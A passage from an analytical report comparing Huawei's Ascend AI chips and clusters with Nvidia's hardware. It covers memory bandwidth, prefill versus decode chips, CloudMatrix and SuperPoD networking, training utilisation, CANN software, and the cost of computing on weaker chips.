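The TPU was 60 times as fast as the GPU on one network but no faster on another. Its memory bandwidth was about a fifth of the GPU's, which limited its speed on four of the six networks. The TPU averaged 23 percent of its peak speed. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that using the GPU's type of memory would have made it two to three times as fast without changing the manufacturing process.

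### Galileo, a simulated 12 nm chip

Nvidia has since adopted much of the same approach with its tensor cores, so the remaining improvements would come mostly from moving less data and reducing the time arithmetic units sit idle. *Defying Moore*, the source of the process-node model described earlier, simulates Galileo, a 12 nm design meant to do both.

Galileo consists of many small tiles, each with a simple processor core, a wide arithmetic unit and a share of the on-chip memory. A GPU keeps thousands of threads running and constantly moves values in and out of large register files. Galileo has no such files and instead uses a small controller in each tile to send data to the tiles that need it before they request it. One message can supply several tiles. Another circuit rearranges matrices into the order the arithmetic units require. The design therefore works efficiently on smaller batches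 of data, which fit more easily on the chip and need less memory bandwidth.

The article sizes one version, G7, to compete with Nvidia's 7 nm A100, and another, G5, to compete with the 5 nm H100.

| | G7 | A100 | G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die area | 498 mm² | 840 mm² | 830 mm² | 840 mm² |
| Peak FP16 speed (teraFLOP/s) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Clock speed | 2.4 GHz | 1.4 GHz | 2.4 GHz | 1.4 GHz |
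| HBM stacks | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Speed running trained models | 2.5× the A100 | 1 | 1.4× the H100 | 1 |
| Speed in training | 2.2× the A100 | 1 | 1.1× the H100 | 1 |

Nobody has built either version. To estimate their speed, the researchers recorded the sequence of operations in six standard AI programs from the MLPerf benchmark: image classification, object detection, speech recognition, recommendation, medical imaging and the language model BERT. They then calculated how long each operation would take in a tile, on the network between tiles and in external memory. They estimated area and power from published models of similar circuits, scaled to 12 nm. For the GPUs, they used Nvidia's published results and some measurements of their own, and chose the batch size at which the GPU was fastest.

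The G7 and the A100 have nearly the same peak speed, so the G7 can be 2.5 times as fast only if the A100 averages no more than about 40 percent of its peak. Better GPU software could recover some of the unused capacity without new hardware.

Galileo's clock speed is another optimistic assumption. It is 1.7 times the A100's, even though Galileo uses slower transistors. Simple cores can often run faster than complicated ones, but a simulation cannot show that 2,048 of them would do so within 200 watts. If both versions ran at 1.4 GHz and their performance fell in proportion, the G7 would still be about 1.5 times as fast as the A100 when running trained models, but the G5 would be slower than the H100.

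Even in the simulation, most of the advantage disappears against the H100. The G5 fills the largest die a factory can print and still has only 78 percent of the H100's peak speed. It also loses to the H100 at training BERT, because the H100 automatically converts much of that work to FP8. A 12 nm chip could use FP8 too, as the article points out, but the simulated Galileo does not.

The choice of programs matters most for today's language models. Unlike them, BERT takes in a whole passage at once and does not generate text word by word. Generation depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and the G7 has two stacks of HBM, which run at a lower speed than the A100's five. The G7 would probably be less than half as fast as the A100 at producing text for a single user.

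### Memory on top of logic

Some Chinese designers want to solve the bandwidth problem without HBM. Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, proposes bonding 18 nm memory directly onto 14 nm logic, according to TrendForce (2025). He argues that Chinese suppliers alone could produce such a chip and that it could approach the performance of Nvidia's 4 nm processors.

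HBM sits beside the logic die, so all its wires must cross the die's edge. Memory on top of the die can connect across its whole face, which leaves room for many more wires. Each wire is also shorter and uses less energy per bit. Hybrid bonding, the technique Huawei uses to stack logic, makes these dense connections possible. Wei would combine this with "software-defined" circuits, which software can rearrange to suit each program.

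Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* gives a speed of 120 teraFLOP/s for Wei's proposal. Nvidia's 4 nm chips are far faster, so his claim to rival them can only hold for programs that spend most of their time waiting for data.

A Shanghai start-up, Dongfang Suanxin, launched a much faster chip of this kind, the DF1000, on 13 July 2026 (SMM, *The world's first software-defined near-memory computing 3D chip was released in Shanghai*, 2026). According to the company, the chip reaches 520 teraFLOP/s at BF16, a 16-bit format, and has 6.4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth (Mujtaba, *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*, 2026). The table compares these figures with those of two chips from earlier sections, whose 16-bit speeds are estimated as half their FP8 speeds.

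| Chip | Process | 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF1000 | 14 nm | 520 | 6.4 TB/s | 81 |
| Ascend 950DT | SMIC N+3 (7 nm class) | about 500 | 4 TB/s | 125 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4 nm | about 2,250 | 8 TB/s | 281 |

If these figures are accurate in practice, a 14 nm chip has matched Huawei's best chip in arithmetic speed and beaten it in bandwidth. The arithmetic speed is plausible, since Galileo's simulation gets 590 teraFLOP/s from one very large 12 nm die. The DF1000 comes within 20 percent of the B300's bandwidth but has less than a quarter of its arithmetic speed. Wei's comparison with 4 nm chips could therefore be roughly right for generating text but badly wrong for training.

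Peak figures also don't account for heat, which is a particular problem for this design. Memory cells lose their charge faster when hot, and here they sit directly on the part of the chip that produces the most heat. Small devices are an easier place to start. The Shanghai firm Guangyu Xinchen says it has moved its TC1000, a stacked chip for devices outside data centres, from testing to mass production, as Hsiao (2026) reports in the trade paper DIGITIMES.

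### Why prompts and answers need different chips

Huawei saves HBM in a simpler way, by leaving it out of chips that hardly need it. A language model first processes the user's prompt, a phase called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode.

Prefill and decode both take roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. During prefill, the chip already has the whole prompt, so it can fetch each parameter once and apply it to thousands of tokens. During decode, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch all the parameters again for every new token.

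Suppose the chip processes *n* tokens each time it goes through the parameters, and each parameter takes up *b* bytes. Then

operations per byte fetched = 2*n* / *b*

To keep its arithmetic units busy, a chip must perform at least as many operations per byte read from memory as its arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT use the same logic dies, so both perform 1 petaFLOP/s at FP8. The 950PR has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT has 4, so they need 625 and 250 operations per byte. With one-byte parameters and two operations per parameter for each token, the 950PR must process 313 tokens at a time and the 950DT 125. Many prompts are longer than that, but generating an answer for a single user supplies only one token at a time.

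The effect shows up in a model with 80 billion one-byte parameters that answers a 4,000-token prompt with 500 tokens. The times for this example assume peak speeds and count only the work on the parameters.

| | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the prompt | 0.64 seconds | 0.64 seconds |
| Generating the answer | 25 seconds | 10 seconds |

HBM makes no difference to the first row but changes the second by a factor of 2.5. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper kind of memory that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT could already make in large numbers in early 2026. A purported photograph supports this, since the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the 950PR will be half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026, so half of those chips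 would need no HBM.

Operators can make decode more efficient by serving many users together, because one pass through the parameters then produces a token for each of them. The gain is limited because each conversation needs its own KV cache, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier text. The chip has to store this cache and reread it for each new token, so long conversations take up both memory and bandwidth.

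Splitting the phases also means that the ratio of the two chips has to match the workload. In the example above, a 950DT serving one user at a time would need a 950PR only 6 percent of the time. If it served 20 users at once, it would finish two answers a second and need 1.3 of them to process the prompts. With longer answers, each 950DT would need fewer 950PRs. A customer whose workload changes can end up with idle 950PRs and too few 950DTs. The 950PR also has to send the KV cache to the 950DT, which adds network traffic.

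### What Nvidia can copy

These designs can also be used with newer processes. In August 2025, the American start-up d-Matrix announced its own plan to stack memory in AI chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *D-Matrix reveals plan to break through AI's 'memory wall'* (2025), and Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has long-term plans to put memory on top of logic. If both sides adopt the same design, the side with better transistors is ahead again. In the node model in *Defying Moore*, that advantage is 1.45-fold between 7 nm and 3 nm, or about 2.5-fold with time shares measured on BERT. The higher figure may be more accurate for an efficient design, because a chip that spends less time waiting for memory gains more from faster arithmetic.

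In 2019, Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to measure how much specialised chips owe to design. They used the data sheets of 2,613 processors and GPUs to model how fast a chip should be, given its process, area, clock speed and power. They then divided each chip's actual improvement by the improvement this model predicted:

return on specialisation = total gain / gain from better transistors

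Bitcoin-mining chips became 510 times as fast per square millimetre in under four years. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, which leaves only a factor of 1.7 for design.

| Type of chip | Total gain in speed | Gain from design |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin miners | 510× (per mm²) | 1.7× |
| Video decoders | up to 64× | none |
| GPUs running games | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× |
| Reprogrammable chips running AlexNet, an image-recognition network | about 24× | up to 6× |

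The largest design gain usually came when an industry first switched to specialised chips. The first dedicated Bitcoin miners were about a thousand times as fast per square millimetre as an ordinary processor, but later ones improved mainly through newer manufacturing processes, because there are only so many ways to arrange a fixed calculation on a fixed number of transistors. In a summary for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff write that "optimization gains are non-recurring". They call the point at which designers run out of improvements the accelerator wall.

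Neural networks were the exception in 2019, and Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's progress suggests that design has continued to matter more than the process node. Because AI programs keep changing, unlike the Bitcoin calculation, designers also keep getting new chances to improve their chips. But the study is probably right that each improvement works only once. Nvidia and Huawei already use the improvements that made the first TPU so much faster than a GPU. Nvidia would also reach any limit on design improvements first. Huawei could then catch up in design, but it would still have worse transistors.

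### When a slower chip is good enough

Huawei can make a useful product without beating Nvidia. Its customers cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips, so they judge an Ascend chip by whether it can do the job at a price they can pay. Epoch AI similarly argues that Huawei may not need to match Nvidia's chips if it can build a good enough system around its own.

This reply is strongest where the job has a fixed requirement. Google's application needed answers in 7 milliseconds, and a faster chip would not have made it much more useful. In the example above, a 950DT produces 50 tokens a second for one user, which is much faster than most people read. A B300 could produce 100, but a reader would hardly benefit.

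The argument that older transistors are good enough is weaker where more speed is always useful. A developer training a model to compete with American ones can use all the computing power it can get, and an AI agent that writes thousands of tokens before anyone reads them finishes sooner on a faster chip. In these cases, what counts as good enough depends on competitors' hardware, which keeps improving.

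An adequate chip also needs adequate software, which is harder to write for specialised designs because programmers have to adapt their work to an unfamiliar layout. *Defying Moore* identifies software as a significant obstacle for any new design. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software may eventually improve, since developers with few alternatives have more reason to fix it than to avoid it.

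Production is another limit. In *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, Ma (2026) reports that Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI strategy institute, considers specialised designs and computing close to memory important directions for China, but warns that "an innovative chip architecture alone is not enough" if factories cannot keep up. Designs for 14 nm have an advantage here because SMIC has made 14 nm chips since 2019, and making them does not use its scarce 7 nm capacity.

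## Linking many weaker chips into one system

Huawei's main answer to its slower chips is to connect more of them. Before Huawei's September 2026 launch, The Straits Times reported that the company said its networking could make up for the shortcomings of single chips, and that the networking would soon allow clusters of up to 100,000 Ascend chips. Huawei had already built CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Huawei, describe a system in which "everything can be pooled, treated equally, and combined freely".

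Chips that share a job have to exchange data and wait for each other, so the system is slower than the sum of its chips' speeds. Huawei's approach works only if this loss stays small as the number of chips grows.

### What has to travel between chips

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. Developers can split the work in several ways, and they usually combine them.

| Way of splitting | What each chip holds | What travels |
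|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and its own share of the training data | The corrections each copy has calculated, once per training step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, within every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | The output of the last of those layers |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's experts (sub-networks, of which each token uses only a few) | Tokens on their way to an expert and back |

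Tensor parallelism needs the fastest network because the next calculation usually can't start until the partial results have arrived. Pipeline parallelism sends much less data but leaves chips idle, since the last chip has nothing to do until the first piece of work has passed through all the others. If a pipeline has *p* stages, the developer cuts each batch into *m* pieces, and each chip holds *v* separate groups of layers, then

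idle share = (*p* − 1) / (*v* × *m* + *p* − 1)

Huawei's Pangu team used a 16-stage pipeline to train a model with 718 billion parameters. According to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), the idle share was 19 percent with an ordinary pipeline and 10.5 percent after the team gave each chip two groups of layers. Both figures fit the formula with *m* = 64.

Using five times as many chips would increase the share of time they sit idle. A pipeline of 80 stages would be idle 38 percent of the time. Five copies of the 16-stage pipeline would be idle 37 percent of the time, because each copy would get only a fifth of the batch. A larger batch would reduce the idle time, but beyond a certain size, enlarging the batch adds little to what the model learns in each step.

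*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives rough figures for these losses. The loss from exchanging data is 10–15 percent when 64 chips split the model's parameters among themselves, and a four-stage pipeline adds another 15–25 percent. The guide recommends aiming for utilisation above 40 percent in training.

### Eight strong chips or forty weak ones

Suppose *N* chips share one layer by tensor parallelism. Each performs *s* operations per second, and the layer needs *W* operations in total. The chips then have to add up their partial results, which take up *D* bytes, and every chip needs the sum. In the usual method, each chip sends almost 2*D* bytes, however many chips take part. If each can send *b* bytes per second, then

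time = *W* / (*N* × *s*) + 2 × (*N* − 1)/*N* × *D*/*b*

Suppose eight strong chips do the arithmetic in 8 milliseconds and *D* is 1 gigabyte. Forty chips, each a fifth as fast, would also take 8 milliseconds to do the arithmetic.

| Chips | Bandwidth per chip | Arithmetic | Communication | Share of time spent on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 strong | 900 GB/s | 8 ms | 1.9 ms | 80% |
| 40 weak | 900 GB/s | 8 ms | 2.2 ms | 79% |
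| 40 weak | 400 GB/s | 8 ms | 4.9 ms | 62% |
| 40 weak | 100 GB/s | 8 ms | 19.5 ms | 29% |

The weak chips keep up only if each has as fast a link as a strong chip, even though each does only a fifth of the arithmetic. Together, the forty weak chips send 78 gigabytes, compared with 14 for the strong chips. The last row, which uses the bandwidth between Nvidia's racks, shows that forty weak chips connected by an ordinary data-centre network would spend most of their time waiting for data. This is why Huawei wants such a large scale-up domain.

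Huawei's newer hardware connects weaker chips with a fast network. An Ascend 950 can send about 1 terabyte a second to the rest of its SuperPoD, slightly more than the 0.9 terabytes of Nvidia's B300, but it has less than a quarter of the B300's FP8 speed. Huawei therefore provides about five times as much network bandwidth per unit of FP8 speed.

Real systems can do better than the table suggests, because they can send one piece of data while calculating the next. The Pangu team overlapped 95 percent of its communication with calculation in this way. But splitting the work more finely makes each chip's share smaller and more awkward to process. An Ascend chip multiplies matrices in blocks of 16 by 16. The team found that slicing small experts could make this less efficient, so it kept each expert whole.

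### How CloudMatrix connects 384 chips

Epoch AI's comparison shows how differently the two companies have built their scale-up domains. The bandwidths are for one direction.

| System | Chips | Bandwidth per chip | Links | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell rack | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | copper | shipping |
| Nvidia Rubin rack | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | copper | second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 576 | 1.8 TB/s | copper and optical | 2028 |
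| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | optical | shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | optical | last quarter of 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 TB/s | optical | last quarter of 2027 |

CloudMatrix fills 16 racks. Twelve hold a total of 48 servers, each with eight Ascend chips, and the other four hold only switches. Data leaving a server passes through one of its seven switch chips, then through one of 112 switch chips in the switch racks, and then into the receiving server. Huawei calls this network Unified Bus. According to Zuo and colleagues, bandwidth between servers is less than 3 percent lower than bandwidth within a server, and sending data between servers adds less than a microsecond of delay.

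The network is non-blocking, so all the chips can send data at full speed at once. Nvidia's rack is also non-blocking. A non-blocking network makes software simpler, because a program runs equally fast on any set of chips in the domain.

A large domain also lets chips share memory. CloudMatrix can store the results of processing earlier prompts in the memory of its general-purpose processors, where any Ascend chip can fetch them. When the store already held results for 90 percent of a prompt, the system processed prompts 2.28 times as fast as it did without the store. Fetching the results over Unified Bus instead of the ordinary cloud network made processing up to 1.52 times as fast.

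Larger linked systems can also help cloud operators allocate more of their chips. In a simulation based on Huawei's records of real jobs, which needed groups of about ten closely connected chips on average, a 384-chip system kept over 94 percent of its chips allocated. A 224-chip system stayed below 91 percent, because more chips were left over in groups too small to use.

### Why 8,192 chips need a hierarchy

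CloudMatrix can't add servers to its current network because its 48 servers already use all 48 ports on each switch in the communication racks. Adding a server would require switches with more ports or another layer of switches, and data would have to cross more switches and optical links if a layer were added. Huawei estimates that the network cost per chip stays nearly constant up to the limit of a two-layer design, but not beyond it.

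Huawei no longer provides full-speed communication between every pair of chips when it links 8,192 of them. In its UB-Mesh design, as Epoch AI describes it, a rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Nearby chips are connected directly. If 64 chips form an eight-by-eight grid, each needs 14 links to reach every other chip in its row and column, whereas linking it to all the others would take 63. A message to a chip in a different row and column takes two hops, passing through another chip on the way.

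Linking chips directly to each other saves switches but makes routing much more complicated, because each chip also has to work as a router. *UB-Mesh* (2025) describes how the system spreads traffic over longer routes when the shortest is not enough. The system must also prevent deadlock, in which messages block each other in a circle and none can move.

The SuperPoD's 1 terabyte a second is therefore the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and a distant chip may receive data more slowly. The developer has to keep the heaviest communication within a rack or pod. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that assigning servers at random can make a job on a 512-GPU cluster take two to three times as long.

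Nvidia could also build a domain of thousands of chips with such a hierarchy, but it has less reason to, because 72 strong chips can already keep most of the heavy traffic inside one rack. Google's latest pods do use a hierarchy, connecting 9,216 TPUs in a network whose speed depends on where the chips sit. A hierarchy is therefore not an obstacle in itself, but Google has spent a decade designing its chips, networks and software to work together, while Huawei's customers would have to adapt their programs to a new system.

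### Why models made of many small experts suit large pods

Most large Chinese models are now mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Each expert layer routes each token to eight of 256 experts.

Such a model is hard to run efficiently on a small group of chips. Each chip has to hold many experts and read all their parameters from memory, often to process only a few tokens at a time. Spreading the experts over more chips reduces the parameters each chip reads and gives each expert tokens from more users.

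In Huawei's test, 160 Ascend 910C chips generated answers together. Each served 96 conversations, for a total of 15,360. With one token per conversation, each expert received an average of 15,360 × 8/256 = 480 tokens at a time. If the expert's parameters are one byte each, the chip does 960 operations for every byte it reads. A 910C needs about 470 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so reading the experts' parameters from memory no longer slows it down. A group of 16 chips with the same number of conversations per chip would do only 96 operations per byte.

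This requires more communication, which is where Huawei's network does best. The table compares the time needed to send tokens to the experts and to collect the results. The Nvidia figures are for H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, in ordinary servers.

| Processors taking part | Sending: H800 | Sending: CloudMatrix | Collecting: H800 | Collecting: CloudMatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
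| 8 | 163 µs | 116 µs | 318 µs | 118 µs |
| 64 | 186 µs | 141 µs | 353 µs | 150 µs |
| 256 | 194 µs | 152 µs | 360 µs | 149 µs |

A processor here means an H800 or one of the two dies in a 910C. With 32 times as many dies, sending takes only 31 percent longer, but CloudMatrix uses its network less efficiently as it grows. When sending tokens to 256 dies, each die reaches 54 gigabytes a second, little more than a quarter of its theoretical bandwidth. Zuo and colleagues call this a bottleneck they have yet to fix. The comparison also doesn't cover Nvidia's 72-chip racks, whose links are far faster than those between H800 servers.

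Epoch AI thinks mixture-of-experts models could suit the larger SuperPoDs too. It cites Huawei's figure that 96 percent of messages in this kind of work are only two bytes long, so how quickly a chip can send and receive messages matters more than the bandwidth of each link. But the other 4 percent of messages probably carry most of the data, since a single token sent to an expert in CloudMatrix takes up 7.5 kilobytes.

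In training, by contrast, the Pangu team spread its model's experts over only four groups of chips, because spreading them more widely caused too much traffic between servers. It used only two groups for a smaller model, described in *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). Connections in these clusters were much slower between servers than within each server, a problem that CloudMatrix should solve.

### Measured speed in answering users

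Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the chips in a CloudMatrix 384 and compared the results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 and H800. The last two columns below are rough estimates of utilisation, based on two operations per active parameter and each chip's peak 8-bit speed. The estimates leave out part of the computation, so true utilisation is somewhat higher.

| System | Prompt tokens per second per chip | Answer tokens per second per chip | Utilisation, prompts | Utilisation, answers |
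|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 5,655 | 1,943 | 28% | 10% |
| H100, running the program SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 | 24% | 8% |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 2,325 | 29% | 9% |
| H800, DeepSeek's own service | 4,026 | 1,850 | 15% | 7% |

Huawei's Ascend chips were about 10 percent slower than H100s at both tasks. This is a good result for a chip with about three-quarters of the H100's 8-bit speed, and it shows that hundreds of linked Ascends can run a very large model without losing most of their speed to communication.

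Huawei's own summary presents the results more favourably. It gives a prompt-processing speed of 6,688 tokens per second, which assumes that every expert gets exactly the same amount of work. Huawei also divides each system's speed by its chip's peak arithmetic speed and concludes that CloudMatrix generates answers more efficiently than the Nvidia systems. But generating answers depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and the 910C has about as much of it as an H100, so dividing by peak arithmetic speed favours the chip with the lower peak.

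The high speeds also depend on serving many users at once. At 1,943 tokens per second per chip, each user waits about 49 milliseconds for the next token. Reducing the wait to 15 milliseconds limited each chip to eight conversations at once and 538 tokens per second.

The 910C contains foreign parts, so these tests are better evidence of how well Huawei's network and software work than of what Huawei can achieve with Chinese-made chips.

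### Measured utilisation in training

Training is a harder test because thousands of chips have to stay synchronised for weeks. Utilisation here is the number of tokens processed per second, times the operations each token needs, divided by the system's peak operations per second. The usual estimate is that each token needs six operations per active parameter, two to calculate the model's output and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

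| Source | Model | Hardware | Utilisation at first | After improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* | Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion parameters | about 6,000 Ascends (4,000 at first) | 18.9% | 30.0% |
| *SLAI T-Rex* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters | CloudMatrix 384 | 11.7% | 34.2% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Beam | Nvidia B300s | – | 21% |

To fit the model to the chip, the Pangu team first simulated about 10,000 designs. It chose one with 61 layers, which, with a few additions, fit evenly into the pipeline. A design with 66 layers would have trained almost 15 percent more slowly per token. Better software then raised utilisation by 59 percent. About a third of this gain came from ensuring that the Ascends did not have to wait for instructions from the general-purpose processors.

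The 30 percent utilisation figure may be too high. The team reports 1.46 million tokens per second. At six operations per token for each of the model's 39 billion active parameters, that comes to about 57 teraFLOP/s per chip, which is 30 percent of a peak of only 190. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a study of training on a newer Ascend system, assumes a peak of about 353 teraFLOP/s for each processor. If the Pangu team's Ascends had a similar peak, the six-operation rule would put their utilisation at about 16 percent. The team may have counted additional operations. Utilisation figures depend on which operations a study counts. *HyperParallel-FSDP* counts only half of the possible comparisons between tokens, because a token isn't compared with later ones. A study that counted them all would report a higher figure for the same run.

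*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, gives a more detailed breakdown of the time spent adapting an existing DeepSeek model, a shorter job than training one from scratch. With the first version of the software, communication took 52 percent of the time the chips spent running operations. Tensor and data parallelism accounted for nearly half of this communication time, the pipeline for over a third, and traffic to and from the experts for only 14.5 percent. Much of the pipeline time was spent waiting for another stage.

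Limited memory caused some of the traffic between processors. Each Ascend processor had only 64 gigabytes, so the team at first had to split every layer four ways. It then changed how the work was divided and moved some data to the general-purpose processors' memory. This let it split the main layers only two ways, which reduced the traffic.

Nvidia's chips also fall far short of their peak speed in training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 percent of peak on B300s, counting six operations per active parameter. Faster chips are harder to keep busy, which partly reduces Nvidia's advantage. At 21 percent, a B300 does about 470 teraFLOP/s of useful work. A 910C at 34.2 percent would do about 240, if each of its two dies has a peak of 353. The B300 would then be about twice as fast in training, compared with three times as fast at peak. This comparison is rough because the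 two percentages come from different models and may count operations differently.

### Failures and optical links

More chips also mean more breakdowns. When one chip fails during training, the whole job usually stops, and the developer restarts it from the last saved copy. Suppose a chip, together with its links, fails once every 50,000 hours on average, and each failure sets the job back an hour. A job on 1,000 strong chips would then stop every 50 hours and lose 2 percent of its time, while a job on 5,000 equally reliable weak chips would stop every 10 hours and lose 10 percent.

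Systems built from weaker chips may well be less reliable, because they need more optical links. Copper cables are cheap and sturdy but work only over short distances, which is why Nvidia packs 72 chips into one rack. CloudMatrix has 5,376 links between its servers and the communication racks, or 14 for each chip. Epoch AI expects large domains to use more power than a 72-chip rack and to fail more often because of the additional parts. Large domains are also hard to assemble. Nvidia had manufacturing problems with its 72-chip racks, and a SuperPoD has over a hundred times as many chips.

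Training loses time to restarts even on Nvidia's hardware. In Beam's training, the slow period after each restart reduced average utilisation from 21 to 18 percent. A similar utilisation figure for a SuperPoD would be more useful than another figure for its peak speed.

### CANN and CUDA

Programs for Nvidia's chips use CUDA, the company's software platform. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, first released in 2018. It includes the driver, a library of ready-made operations, and tools that translate programs written in PyTorch, the most common AI framework, into instructions for Ascend chips. Zuo and colleagues say this makes moving existing work to Ascend "almost friction-free", but Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA and difficult to use.

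Both views have some support, because CANN is good at common operations and much weaker at new ones. In Huawei's tests, it used 77 to 83 percent of a die's 8-bit speed when multiplying large matrices. For the compressed form of attention in DeepSeek-R1, it reached 65 percent of peak arithmetic speed, compared with 67 percent for DeepSeek's own program on an H800. (Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones.)

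DeepSeek-V4 has a newer form of attention that uses only some of the earlier tokens. When the Shenzhen team began, operations of this kind took up about a quarter of the chips' computing time, more than the main matrix multiplications. In the slowest of these operations, the arithmetic circuits were busy less than 10 percent of the time, and the rest was spent moving data and working out where it was stored. Many outside programmers write fast versions of such operations for Nvidia's chips soon after a new model appears. Fewer do so for Ascend, so a laboratory that invents a new design may have to write them itself.

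AI could make this easier. The Shenzhen team built an AI agent that rewrites Ascend operations, tests them and tries again. It made 14 operations about twice as fast on average, and one of them almost 12 times as fast. The hardest operations, for the new attention, became only 9 to 24 percent faster.

Huawei is also changing the hardware. Earlier Ascends apply each instruction to a whole row of numbers, which is efficient but hard to program and incompatible with software written for Nvidia's chips. The Ascend 950 adds support for CUDA's programming model, in which the programmer writes instructions for one small thread and the chip runs thousands of threads together. Huawei has also released much of CANN as open source.

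Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could help improve CANN, as American ones have helped improve CUDA. Laboratories would run into CANN's weaknesses and Huawei would fix them, making it easier for the next laboratory to use. This depends on laboratories using Ascend chips for their most demanding work, but many still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

### DeepSeek's record on Ascend

DeepSeek is the best-known example. After failing to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, it went back to Nvidia's for training but kept using Huawei's to run finished models. It now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. That is half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

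The division between serving users and training models makes technical sense. A service can run as many separate copies of a model, each on a few hundred chips, and if one copy fails, the others keep running. In training, one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands of others. The developer of a service also has to optimise only a finished model, whereas researchers keep changing a model during training.

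DeepSeek may try again. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that the company plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training its V5 model in 2027. The Pangu models show that Huawei's own engineers can train a large model on Ascends, so success with V5 would mainly show that a demanding customer can too. The plan alone is weak evidence of that, given what happened with R2.

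### Measurements still missing

According to Epoch AI, Huawei does not publish the bandwidth between individual pairs of chips in the SuperPoD, or the system's bisection bandwidth, which is the rate at which one half can send data to the other. Bisection bandwidth is the most important missing figure. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how much a job would slow down when it spreads from one pod of 1,024 chips to all eight pods.

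The teams behind the CloudMatrix tests described above were reporting on their own software, and they used the 910C. A fair comparison would have an outside group train the same model on 950DTs and on Nvidia's current racks, count operations the same way, and include time lost to failures. The result could favor either system more than peak speeds suggest, because Nvidia's software is more mature but its chips are harder to keep busy.

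## What it costs to use weaker chips

Even if a SuperPoD worked perfectly, its owner would need more chips, cables and electricity than an Nvidia customer doing the same work. The extra cost depends mainly on chip prices and on how fully the software uses the chips. Electricity makes up only about a tenth of the total, though it gets a lot of attention in this debate.

### A formula for the cost of computing

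An operator's cost per unit of useful computing is its yearly spending divided by the work its chips do in a year:

cost = (*H*/*L* + *P* × *t* × *e*) / (*S* × *u* × *t*)

*H* is the price of a chip plus its share of the servers and network, and *L* is the number of years the operator uses it, so *H*/*L* is the hardware cost per year. *P* is the power used per chip in kilowatts, including servers and cooling, *t* is the number of hours the chip runs in a year, and *e* is the price of a kilowatt-hour. *S* is the chip's peak speed in petaFLOP/s, and *u* is its utilisation. The formula gives the cost of a petaFLOP-hour, which is one petaFLOP/s of useful work sustained for an hour. It leaves out interest, buildings and staff.

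Electricity makes up about a tenth of the combined cost of hardware and electricity for a leading AI supercomputer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus, the largest in early 2025, had 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power requirement of 300 megawatts. Spread over four years, the hardware costs $1.75 billion a year. Running at full power all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, Colossus would use $210 million of electricity, or 11 percent of the combined cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found a similar share for the systems that trained leading models. Energy averaged 9 percent of the cost, compared with 44 percent for AI chips, 29 percent for the rest of the server and 17 percent for the network.

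### Why electricity looked decisive in 2020

By contrast, *Why AI Chips Matter*, an influential 2020 CSET report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, found that using older AI chips made overall costs at least ten times as high, because their larger transistors use so much energy. The report assumes that a chip lasts three years and treats chips made at 16 nm or newer as state of the art.

The model compares a hypothetical 5 nm GPU with equivalent chips made on TSMC's older nodes, back to 90 nm. The 5 nm GPU has a 610 mm² die, the same size as the Nvidia P100's, and costs $426, according to 雷锋网's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020). Manufacturing accounts for $238, design for $108, and packaging and testing for $80.

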